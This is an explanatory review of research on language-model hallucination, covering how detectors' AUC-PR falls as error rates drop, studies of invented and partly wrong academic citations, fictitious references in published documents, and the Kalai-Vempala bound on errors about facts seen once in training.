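Since larger models still made errors, Hron and colleagues tested whether a detector could catch them. They had each language model generate five answers, at temperature 1, for every subject and predicate in its training data, and labelled the answers by checking them against the triplets. They trained each model's detectors on 90% of its answers, and used 5% to adjust the training and 5% for the final test.

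There were two kinds of detector. A sentence detector takes the subject, the predicate and the model's complete answer, and classifies the answer as a hallucination or not. A token detector takes the vector that the model computes for each token of the answer, and is meant to identify the first token that departs from every valid answer. If the only valid answer is "Hull" and the model writes "Leeds", the token detector should flag the first token of "Leeds".

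Each kind of detector also had a small and a large version. The small version added one trainable layer to the language model and kept the other weights fixed, while the large version trained all the weights of a copy of the model. The large version did better. Its size also grew with the language model's, which if anything should have made a larger model's errors easier to catch.

The share of correct verdicts rose with the size of the language model, but that measure is misleading when errors are rare. Hron and colleagues relied on precision and recall instead. A detector scores each answer for how suspicious it is and flags those above a threshold. Recall is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. A lower threshold catches more errors but usually flags more correct answers too. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold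 gives a curve, and the area under it, AUC-PR, is 1 for a perfect detector.

The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) fell as the language models grew. The curves were generally lowest for the largest models and highest for the smallest. Sentence detectors had a higher AUC-PR than token detectors, but both showed the decline.

### How rare errors lower AUC-PR

Hron and colleagues chose AUC-PR because, according to one of their captions, it does not depend on the proportion of hallucinations. This is a mistake. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, sets out the relationship. If a share π of the answers is wrong, and a detector flags a share R of the wrong answers and a share F of the correct ones, then

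precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Precision depends on π, but recall does not, because it equals R. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of errors and flags 5% of correct answers, for 10,000 answers at four error rates.

| Error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 94% |
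| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 400 | 80% |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |

The detector separates wrong answers from right ones equally well in every row. Precision falls only because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to flag by mistake.

The same happens at every other threshold, so the whole curve drops. A detector that assigns scores at random has an AUC-PR equal to the error rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives this baseline as 0.5 when half the cases are positive (here, wrong answers) and 0.09 when there are ten negatives for each positive. AUC-PR also falls for good detectors. Suppose that at every threshold R is the ninth root of F, so flagging 5% of correct answers catches 72% of errors. Integrating the formula over all values of R gives an AUC-PR of about 0.92 when half the answers are wrong and 0.70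 when 5% are.

Hron and colleagues' smallest models made the most errors and their largest made the fewest. AUC-PR would therefore have fallen with size even if every model's errors had been equally easy to recognise. The change in error frequency could explain the direction of their finding, and possibly all of it. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the varying error rates strongly affected the detectors, and that they did not try to adjust for this beyond comparing different thresholds.

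The errors may also have become harder to recognise, since a larger model presumably gets the easy facts right first. Because errors were rarer, the detectors also had fewer wrong answers to learn from. Williams notes that, in principle, the mix of cases in the training data shifts a detector's threshold without changing its precision-recall curve, but a detector with limited training may still learn less from a few errors than from many. However, most of the best model's errors disappeared at temperature zero, so a detector built from a copy of that model might be expected to flag many of them.

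The fall in precision matters to a user whatever its cause. At an error rate of 5%, more than half of the alarms in the table are false, so a user who checks every alarm spends most of that effort checking correct answers and may start to ignore the warnings. But a user who keeps checking has fewer alarms to check (875, down from 4,250) and is left with fewer undetected errors (100, down from 1,000).

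The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC, would separate the two effects. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ROC curve plots R against F, and neither depends on how common errors are, so the ninth-root detector has an AUROC of 0.9 at any error rate. *On protocols and measures for the validation of supervised methods*, a paper on biological networks, demonstrates that the ROC curve doesn't depend on class frequency by listing every negative example three times, which made the precision-recall curve worse but left the ROC curve unchanged.

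Researchers can also keep AUC-PR and recalculate it for the same ratio of wrong to right answers in every model. Williams also discusses "precision gain", which simplifies to 1 − F/R and comes to 0.94 in every row of the table. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) points out that whether a measure should vary with the frequency of positives depends on the context. AUROC is the better guide to whether a model's errors have become harder to recognise, while precision at the model's actual error rate shows users how far to trust an alarm.

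### Later tests on ordinary text

Most later studies that report AUROC on ordinary questions find that it holds steady or rises as models improve. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. It used the probability a model gave its chosen answer to detect errors, treating a low probability as a sign that the answer might be wrong. The table shows some of the paper's averages.

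| Model | Questions answered correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.7% | 0.601 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.83, with exceptions such as Mixtral 8x7B, which answered more questions correctly than Mistral 7B but had a slightly lower AUROC. More training text cannot explain the gain from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 70B, because both were trained on the same amount. The newer Llama 3 8B did much better than Llama 2 7B at almost the same size, but it differed in more than the amount of text. Post-training, which Hron and colleagues' models lacked, may be part of the reason. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it raised AUROC for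 Qwen3 models of all the sizes tested.

Newer models show a similar pattern. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares eight detectors on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The best detector's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67, and only one of the eight did worse on the largest model than on the smallest. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025) reports AUROCs near 0.90 for several large models and below 0.75 for models with 7 billion parameters, although the models came from different developers.

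*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the detector most like Hron and colleagues' own. The detector is a small network that takes the vectors from one of the model's middle layers and predicts whether the model's answer is correct. In tests on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, it helped more with the larger models, the opposite of what Hron and colleagues' conclusion suggests. The two groups agree that middle layers are often more useful for detection than the last one.

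*Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports AUC-PR for Phi-3 models of three sizes. Their error rates differed little and did not clearly decline with size, and detection was about equally good for all three. This fits the explanation that rarer errors, rather than model size itself, lowered AUC-PR in the earlier experiment.

There is less evidence that errors become harder to detect as models grow. *HalluScan* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.582 for Qwen 2.5-1.5B and 0.503 for Qwen 2.5-3B, but these are only two small models, and the choice of detector mattered more than the choice of model. Errors that a model repeats are a more serious problem. Many detectors ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines cases where the model gives the same wrong answer each time. These errors were at least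 as frequent in larger models, and all four types of detector tested did poorly on them, including some that don't rely on disagreement.

This is compatible with a rising AUROC, because AUROC averages over all wrong answers. If a larger model's confidence rises on its correct answers and stays low on most of its mistakes, AUROC goes up even if a group of confident errors remains.

*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) shows how the mix of errors in computer code can shift as models grow. The researchers gave 17 models programming requests that no correct code could satisfy. When the request was impossible in theory, the error rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest. When it involved a plausible but nonexistent JavaScript or Rust software package, the largest models still made something up 85% of the time. A reader could easily mistake such a package for a real one, though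 a program could check its name against a list of existing packages.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) makes the stronger claim that larger models are less reliable in long answers because one false statement leads to more. Between the start and the end of an answer, the share of false statements rose by 14% in relative terms for the smallest Qwen3 model and by 153% for the largest. But the largest model started from a much lower rate, so these percentages work out to a rise from 63% to about 72% for the smallest model and from 11% to about 28% for the largest. The largest model's answers got worse faster, but even at the end they contained a much smaller share of false statements.

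Chakrabarti also tested semantic entropy, a detector that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Its average score on the first false statement in a series fell from 0.365 for the smallest model to 0.255 for one with 8 billion parameters. This drop alone does not show that errors became harder to detect, because larger models may also vary less when they are right. False statements would be harder to pick out only if their scores had moved closer to those of true statements. The comparison within each model is more informative, as the detector scored false statements that directly followed another one about 30% lower than the first in a series, and these later statements were nearly four times as common.

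A detector can be a different model from the one it checks, so a developer can use a strong detector for any model. It is unclear how much the detector's size matters. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) compares seven models as detectors, the largest 18 times the size of the smallest, and finds a difference of only 2.3 percentage points in AUROC. The detector's factual knowledge may matter more. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), models that made fewer factual errors also tended to be better at locating errors in text.

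On some tests, the newest models make too few errors to measure how detectable those errors are. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives no AUROC for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on one set of medical exam questions because each model gave fewer than the five wrong answers it requires. A much longer or harder test would produce more errors, but harder questions may also produce errors of a different kind.

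## Citing academic papers from memory

Academic references are a convenient test of what a model has retained. A reference has separate parts (authors, year, title, journal), so a model can get some right and others wrong. Public databases list most published papers, so a program can check thousands of references against them. Researchers can also run the test on commercial models whose training text is secret.

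### Checking 8,913 references

Smith and colleagues asked 38 models to give ten scholarly references from memory on each of 24 topics. The topics came in six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow, such as health, infectious disease, malaria prevention and insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria. The models produced 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested.

The program SourceVerify looked up each reference in Google Scholar, the open catalogue OpenAlex and other indexes, and compared its parts with the closest record. The title and the identifier (such as a DOI) each had a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and the journal 0.15 each. A correct part added its weight to the score, a wrong part subtracted it, and a part the program couldn't confirm added nothing. The program ignored parts missing from the reference.

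Suppose a model cites a real paper by the invented engineer Edda Quenby, without an identifier, and gets only the year wrong. The correct parts add 0.60 and the wrong year subtracts 0.15, which leaves 0.45. Dividing that by the total weight of 0.75 gives a score of 0.60. If the model also gets the authors wrong, the score drops to 0.07, although the paper still exists. An average score is therefore not the share of references that point to real papers. The researchers then used a language model to rate each reference's relevance to the topic as 1, ½ or 0, and multiplied the two scores to get what they call quality.

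Human raters checked 288 of the references, and the program agreed with 94.4% of their ratings. In all 17 disagreements, the program had failed to confirm a real paper whose reference had at least one wrong detail. The program never accepted an invented paper in this sample, so its scores are more likely to be too low than too high. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four researchers ran this comparison and left his ratings out.

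### A formula for size and topic

The main analysis used 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All 16 were dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. Smith and colleagues fitted this formula to their scores:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. Entering 8,000,000,000 instead of 8 for a small model would give almost perfect quality on every topic. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

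The topic of climate change has about 1,200,000 works. For this topic and a model with 8 billion parameters, the sum in brackets is 1.48 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 6.08 − 5.19, or about −1.06, so the predicted quality is σ(−1.06), or 0.26. The table gives three more cases calculated the same way.

| Topic | 8 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change (1,200,000 works) | 0.26 | 0.81 |
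| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) | 0.04 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, a model needs about 26 times as many parameters to reach the same citation quality on rural school dropout as on climate change. Quality reaches 0.5 at about 41 billion parameters for climate change and at about 1.1 trillion for rural school dropout.

The largest model of known size in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was not used to fit the formula. It scored 0.90 on climate change, close to the predicted 0.91, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout, well below the predicted 0.56. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, roughly 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the fitted models, which had at most 405 billion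 parameters, and a near-perfect list of ten may be unrealistic when only 32 works match the topic.

The formula accounts for 60% of the variation among the 384 combinations of model and topic, with size accounting for 42 percentage points and topic for 18. Some of the rest is probably chance, since each combination has at most ten references, but models of the same size also differ widely. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32 on average and Qwen3 8B scored 0.05. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters scored 0.61 and 0.45. GPT-OSS 120B, a mixture-of-experts model that was also outside the fit, scored 0.14, less than half the score of Llama 3.1 8B.

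The formula has no term for the total amount of training text. *S* is meant to reflect how much of that text concerns a topic, but the researchers could not see the training text, so they used OpenAlex counts as a stand-in. A topic with more works also has more papers to choose from, so *S* combines the effect of having more papers to choose from with the effect of more training text on the topic.

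The study was also correlational. The researchers didn't change how often a topic appeared in the training text while keeping the model the same, as Kandpal and colleagues did when they deleted documents and retrained. The study also covered only one kind of fact, requested in English with one prompt. Birthplaces or drug doses might follow a different curve.

### Where the formula came from

Smith and colleagues start from superposition, treating each stored fact as a signal subject to interference from the others. They make several assumptions to derive a formula from this.

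They begin with how unevenly facts occur. Within a topic, they take the frequency of the *k*th most common fact to be proportional to S^δ/k^a, where *a* is about 1.23 according to OpenAlex. The strength of a fact's signal is its frequency raised to some power *b*. Interference falls as 1/√N, where *N* is the number of dimensions available for facts, and *N* grows as some power *g* of the parameter count. The model then recalls every fact whose signal exceeds the interference, down to a rank *k**:

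k* ∝ P^(g/2ab) · S^(δ/a)

Log *k** is a weighted sum of log *P* and log *S* plus a constant, the same form as the expression inside σ.

Smith and colleagues present this as a motivation for their formula, not a derivation. They assumed three power laws, for frequency, signal and dimensions, but could measure only the combined exponents, so they cannot test each assumption separately. They chose σ because it keeps quality between 0 and 1, but the theory does not require that particular curve. The measurement also doesn't quite match the theory, because *k** counts everything a model can recall, whereas each model in the experiment picked its own ten references and probably favoured the ones it had retained best.

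One further result does fit the account. If more parameters lower the interference, larger models should also recall papers that the training text mentions less often. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters. Larger models' correct references therefore include more papers that a reader may never have heard of, which could make it harder to judge a list by whether the titles look familiar.

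### Templates, corrupted references and the ceiling

The curve of σ is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. Smith and colleagues describe typical behaviour in each regime.

The models at the bottom of the range fill in a template. Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, and the program could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references on political science were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, each with a different year. Qwen3 8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every one of the 24 topics. Anyone who read such a list in full would probably become suspicious without looking anything up.

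In the middle, quality rises with size and topic frequency, and models often cite a real paper but get some of its details wrong. At the top, gains are small. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.85. Imperfect recall is only part of the reason these scores stay below 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.92 for reference accuracy, but the relevance rating lowered its overall score to 0.81.

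The table shows how the mix changed across Llama models. "In between" covers references that cite a real paper but get a detail wrong, and references that the program could not settle and marked for a human to check. The last column divides the "in between" share by the share of all references that were not fully verified.

| Parameters | Fully verified | In between | Unverified | In between, as a share of faulty references |
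|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 30% | 28% | 42% | 40% |
| 70 billion | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| 405 billion | 72% | 15% | 13% | 54% |

Up to 40% of the smallest model's faulty references were partly right, compared with up to 54% of the largest model's. These are upper limits because they include references marked for human review, and raters who checked a sample of those judged the paper not to be real in 52 of 66 ratings. Smith and colleagues don't break these ratings down by model size, so the partly right share may have risen less than the table suggests, or not at all.

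If the rise is real, readers may miss a larger share of the faults. A search for the title of an invented paper finds nothing. If the title is real but a co-author is wrong, the search finds the paper, and many readers would stop there. In the extreme case where readers notice every unverified reference and miss every partly wrong one, they would miss 40% of the faults in the small model's list and 54% in the large model's. But the number of missed faults would fall from 28 to 15 per 100 references, so readers of the larger model's list would still be better off. This calculation is hypothetical, since the study did not test readers.

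A partly right reference also tends to do less harm because it leads to a real paper that a reader can open and judge. The paper may still not support the claim it is cited for.

### Which details go wrong first

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were completely correct. Another 68 matched a real paper but contained at least one error, and 17 matched no known paper.

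Citation counts, a rough measure of how often a paper's details appear in the training text, predicted how accurate a reference would be. For references that matched a real paper, Niimi found a correlation of 0.75 between the logarithm of the citation count and the similarity of the model's version to the true one. A fitted curve had its midpoint at about 90 citations. Above about 1,200 citations, according to Niimi, the model reproduces references almost word for word.

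That upper threshold is rough, because it is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a cluster of near-perfect references visible in a plot of the data. The median citation count was 818 and only 15 references were completely correct, so most of the references to highly cited papers also contained a mistake. For example, the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation had more than 12,000 citations, but GPT-4.1 got only its title and first author right and gave the wrong year and publication.

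Models can also mix up highly cited papers. GPT-4.1 cited "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with Ian Goodfellow as first author. Goodfellow and his co-authors published two famous papers with nearly identical titles, and other researchers have written reviews of the subject. The model combined these into a paper that does not exist. Someone who knows the field would recognise the authors and most of the title, which probably makes the mistake harder to spot.

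The model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than other details. Co-authors and journals became accurate only from about 1,000 citations. Niimi suggests that titles and first authors appear all over the web, while the other details appear mainly in reference lists. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count. Niimi's explanation is that the model guesses a period when the topic was popular. The prompt may also explain this, because it included a request for recent papers and a sample entry dated 2023. All four references that Niimi uses to illustrate the model's errors are also dated 2023.

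A much larger study, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern for authors but not for years. The researchers took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply it without web search. They looked up every title in four indexes and checked possible matches by hand. They counted a reference as verifiable if the title was real and at least one identifier led to the same paper.

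Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find, and 14.9% were correct in every detail. Among the verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% had the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. The usual mistake was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. A reader who checks only the details shown in a short citation, such as "Quenby et al., 1987", would miss this mistake.

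Unlike Smith and colleagues' "in between" group, these partly right references definitely point to real papers. In every company's range, the smallest model tested gave the fewest verifiable references. The rate was 2.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 36.5% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick. The smallest model of all, Ministral 3B, gave no verifiable references and invented the paper in 98.4% of its responses, so a title search would reveal almost all of its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented the paper in only 13.0% of its responses, but only 19.9% were completely correct. It seldom declined, so roughly two thirds of its responses named a real paper but got something wrong.

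Wrong details in verifiable references can become common as models stop inventing whole papers, then rarer as the models learn the details. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references at similar rates (77.6% and 76.6%), but only 23.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses were verifiable with a wrong detail, compared with 56.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another 54.6% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses were completely correct. Topaz and colleagues stress that their comparisons cannot separate the effects of size and training.

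Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented papers, at 10.2% of responses, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented the paper in 21.3% of cases.

Both studies of many models included Claude Opus 4.6, which did much better in Smith and colleagues' test, where the models could choose any ten papers on a topic. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit a particular passage, which is closer to how an author might use a chatbot while writing. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that the researchers removed had been invented, so there may have been no obvious paper for the models to name. But the researchers accepted any real paper, and adjusting for the mix of passages changed the results little.

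### Invented references in published documents

In April 2026 South Africa published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. On 26 April the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it because its reference list contained fictitious sources. He said the most plausible cause was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them, the government news agency reported in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). In a letter cited in iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations*, a civil rights group said at least six of the 67 sources were invented. The other references probably made the list look sound, and the cabinet approved the draft before anyone publicly identified the false ones.

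Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Even before chatbots existed, some references matched no known title because of typing errors and gaps in the databases. The researchers took that earlier rate as a baseline and attributed the later increase to language models. They estimate that four collections of papers gained about 147,000 non-existent references in 2025. Most of the increase came from papers in which only a small proportion of references had no match.

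Few of these references were caught before publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv, a website for preprints, got past its moderators, who don't routinely check reference lists. They also compared preprints from the biology site bioRxiv with the versions later published in journals, and 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there. The journal versions had been edited and peer reviewed, though it is unclear how many editors or reviewers looked up any references.

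An earlier audit by Topaz's group, summarised in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), found an invented reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Models improved over the same period, so the increase probably reflects more authors using them and is not evidence that newer models invent more references.

These counts leave out most references that are only partly right. Zhao and colleagues searched by title, so a real title with invented co-authors normally counted as valid. Title searches may also become less reliable, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that other papers cite. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries for papers that do not seem to exist, so a reader who looks up an invented title may now find an entry for it.

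## Facts that appear only once in the training data

A published paper is usually mentioned in many places, such as other papers' reference lists, library indexes and its authors' web pages, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear only in a single obituary. Birthdays follow no rule, so a model that hasn't seen the date can only guess it. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts arbitrary, in contrast to systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow a rule that a model can learn. They proved that a pretrained model that meets certain conditions must get arbitrary facts wrong at a rate close to the share of its training facts that appear exactly once.

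### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Suppose a corpus contains *N* statements, each giving one person's birthday. Each is drawn independently at random from everything people write about birthdays, so famous people appear often and most others rarely or never. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement will be about someone the corpus doesn't mention. It can't be counted directly because those people are not in the data. Good-Turing estimation estimates it by dividing the number of people who appear exactly once by *N*. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and it goes back to Alan Turing.

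Removing statements from the corpus one at a time shows why this works. A removed statement is new to the rest of the corpus only if no other statement mentions the same person, which means that the person appeared exactly once. The share of the *N* statements that would be new is therefore the number of people who appear once, divided by *N*. With a million statements, the estimate is within about 0.6 percentage points of the true missing mass at least 99% of the time.

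For example, suppose that 1,000 statements give the birthdays of 100 well-known people eight times each and 200 other people once each. The estimate is 200/1,000, so about one in five further statements will be about someone new. (The 200 make up two thirds of the 300 people, but the estimate divides by statements, not people.) A model with a perfect memory would know all 300 birthdays. But if people ask about each birthday as often as they write about it, about a fifth of their questions would be about birthdays the model had never seen.

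### The lower bound

In their first version, Kalai and Vempala considered a model that writes statements without being asked anything. Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They define the singleton rate, *sr*, as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. (Other papers call it the monofact rate.) They assume that the training data contain no errors and that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Then, whatever the training method, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

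error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

*E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies by question. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is about 0.5 percentage points. The third term accounts for random variation in which facts the training data include. The last term, δ, measures how far the model is from being calibrated, in a sense explained below.

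Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That figure leaves out the correction terms. With δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum is 18.9% for a billion training examples. For a million, it is 7.7%, because the third term subtracts 11.8 points, and for 10,000 the formula gives no positive minimum.

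The bound cannot be made much higher. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its training data and picks a random date for everyone else. In the example with 1,000 statements, it would get about 200 of the next 1,000 questions wrong, which almost exactly matches the singleton rate. Real models also forget facts they have seen once, so they may do worse.

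### The proof idea

The proof turns the language model into a classifier that judges whether statements are valid. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true, drawn as they occur in the training data, and half are false, picked at random. The classifier accepts an answer if the language model gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − 2/E − δ

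The classifier can make a mistake by accepting a false answer. Each false answer makes up 1/(2E) of the test for its question, but the classifier accepts it only if the language model writes it with a probability above 1/E. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the language model's error rate as to the classifier's.

The classifier can also reject a true answer, and calibration matters for this kind of error. Suppose 20% of the answers in the training data fall below the threshold. A calibrated model must then also write answers from below the threshold about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these must be wrong, because a question has only two valid answers (the right one and "I don't know"), and below the threshold each has a probability of at most 1/E.

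The classifier does badly on people who are missing from the training data. Training cannot depend on a birthday that the data don't contain, so we can treat it as drawn at random after training. No classifier can then do better than chance. For instance, if the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each gets less than 1/364, and the classifier rejects the true date along with the false ones. It therefore misclassifies half the test statements about missing people. Doubling their contribution to the misclassification rate gives an error rate equal to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

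The δ in these formulas compares how often the model's answers lie above the threshold with how often answers in the training data do. Requiring δ to be small is weaker than requiring ordinary calibration, which concerns every level of confidence. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the answers above the threshold, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss, and δ equals the slope of the loss in that direction.

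Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with very simple models that predict each item in a list from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 film facts that listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 50%. This share stayed well below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose, which the bound allows for.

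Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating some training examples. This reduced hallucination by up to 40%, and repeating as little as 5% of the examples could be enough. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. This supports the role of calibration in the theorem, although the evidence comes from these simple models and from language models fine-tuned on biographies, not from full-scale pretraining. The paper lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers.

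### What more training text does to the bound

More text lowers the bound only if it lowers the singleton rate. How fast that happens depends on how unevenly facts occur. Kalai and Vempala note that in data that follow a power law, the fraction of distinct items that appear exactly once often stays constant as the dataset grows.

A calculation for a hypothetical corpus illustrates this. The corpus consists of *N* independent random draws from an unlimited population of facts, in which the *k*th most common fact has a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.23. The exponent is the value Smith and colleagues obtained for academic papers.

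A fact is likely to have appeared by now if its frequency is above roughly 1/N. That is true of ranks up to about N^(1/1.23), so the number of distinct facts in the corpus, *D*, grows in proportion to N^0.813. The probability that the next draw is new equals the rate at which *D* grows, which is the derivative of *D* with respect to *N*:

probability that the next fact is new = 0.813 × D/N

Good-Turing estimation puts the same probability at S/N, where *S* is the number of facts that appear once. Setting the two expressions equal gives S = 0.813 × D, so about 81% of the distinct facts appear only once, whatever the size of the corpus. Because D/N is proportional to N^−0.187, the probability of a new fact falls by a factor of 10^0.187, or about 1.5, for each tenfold increase in data.

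| Facts drawn | Distinct facts | Facts that appear once | Share of distinct facts that appear once | Probability that the next fact is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 102,000 | 83,000 | 81% | 8.3% |
| 1 billion | 28 million | 23 million | 81% | 2.3% |
| 1 trillion | 7.7 billion | 6.2 billion | 81% | 0.6% |

The last column is the singleton rate used in the theorem. It falls because a growing share of draws repeat common facts. If users ask about facts as often as people write about them, about 2% of questions to a model trained on a billion draws concern a fact absent from its training data, down from 8% with a million draws. If questions are instead picked at random from the list of distinct facts, there is no such improvement, because four in five of those facts still appear only once. A model is unlikely to retain most of these, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that reliable storage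 takes many exposures.

More text helps a model learn individual facts. Most of the 83,000 facts that appear once in a million draws would appear several more times in a billion. But the larger corpus also contains millions of even rarer facts, which replace them as the rarest. A user who tests a new model on the old obscure questions may find it much better, even though it knows the rarest facts in its larger corpus no better than the previous model knew the rarest facts in the smaller one.

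The results depend a good deal on the assumptions. With an exponent of 2, the share of distinct facts that appear once would be 50%, and each tenfold increase in data would cut the probability of a new fact by a factor of 3.2. Real populations are also finite, so the 81% would shrink towards zero once a corpus had mentioned nearly everyone several times. Web pages aren't independent draws either, because they contain text copied from one another, and developers remove many of the copies before training.

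### Facts and models outside the theorem

The theorem does not explain errors about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala point out that academic references are such facts, since even a paper that nobody cites is usually listed in several places. They suggest limited model capacity as one possible reason that models still invent references. The bound therefore cannot explain most of the citation errors counted by Smith et al. and Topaz et al.

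It also covers only how often a model is wrong, not how easily anyone can detect the errors. A model that memorises every birthday in its training data and guesses the rest would give known dates a probability near 100% and each guessed date a probability of 1/365. A program with access to those probabilities could pick out every guess, but a reader who sees only the date could not.

Kalai and Vempala's result applies to calibrated pretrained models, and post-training can change a model's calibration. Despite their paper's title, they say the result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues cite measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which found it well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

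The easiest way for a model to avoid errors is to abstain. Suppose a model knows the birthdays of everyone in its training data and replies "I don't know" about everyone else. If one question in five is about someone absent from the data, the model abstains on 20% of questions and makes no errors. The theorem still holds because this model is badly calibrated in the sense the theorem uses. All of its replies have a probability above the threshold, compared with 80% of the answers in the training data, so δ is 20 points and the bound drops to zero.

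A calibrated model may also output "I don't know", but only about as often as such answers appear in its training data, and people seldom write that they don't know someone's birthday. Post-training could make a model abstain more often, although benchmark grading usually rewards guessing.

### Objections and replies

Some researchers make the stronger claim that every possible language model must hallucinate. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give several arguments for this in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. In one, they list all computable models and all possible questions, then define the correct answers so that the first differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second differs from the second model's answer to the second question, and so on, which means every model gets at least one question wrong. Another argument uses the halting problem, the task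 of deciding whether any given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve it in every case, so any model that always answers yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. They also argue that a model of finite size cannot reproduce an unlimited number of unrelated facts.

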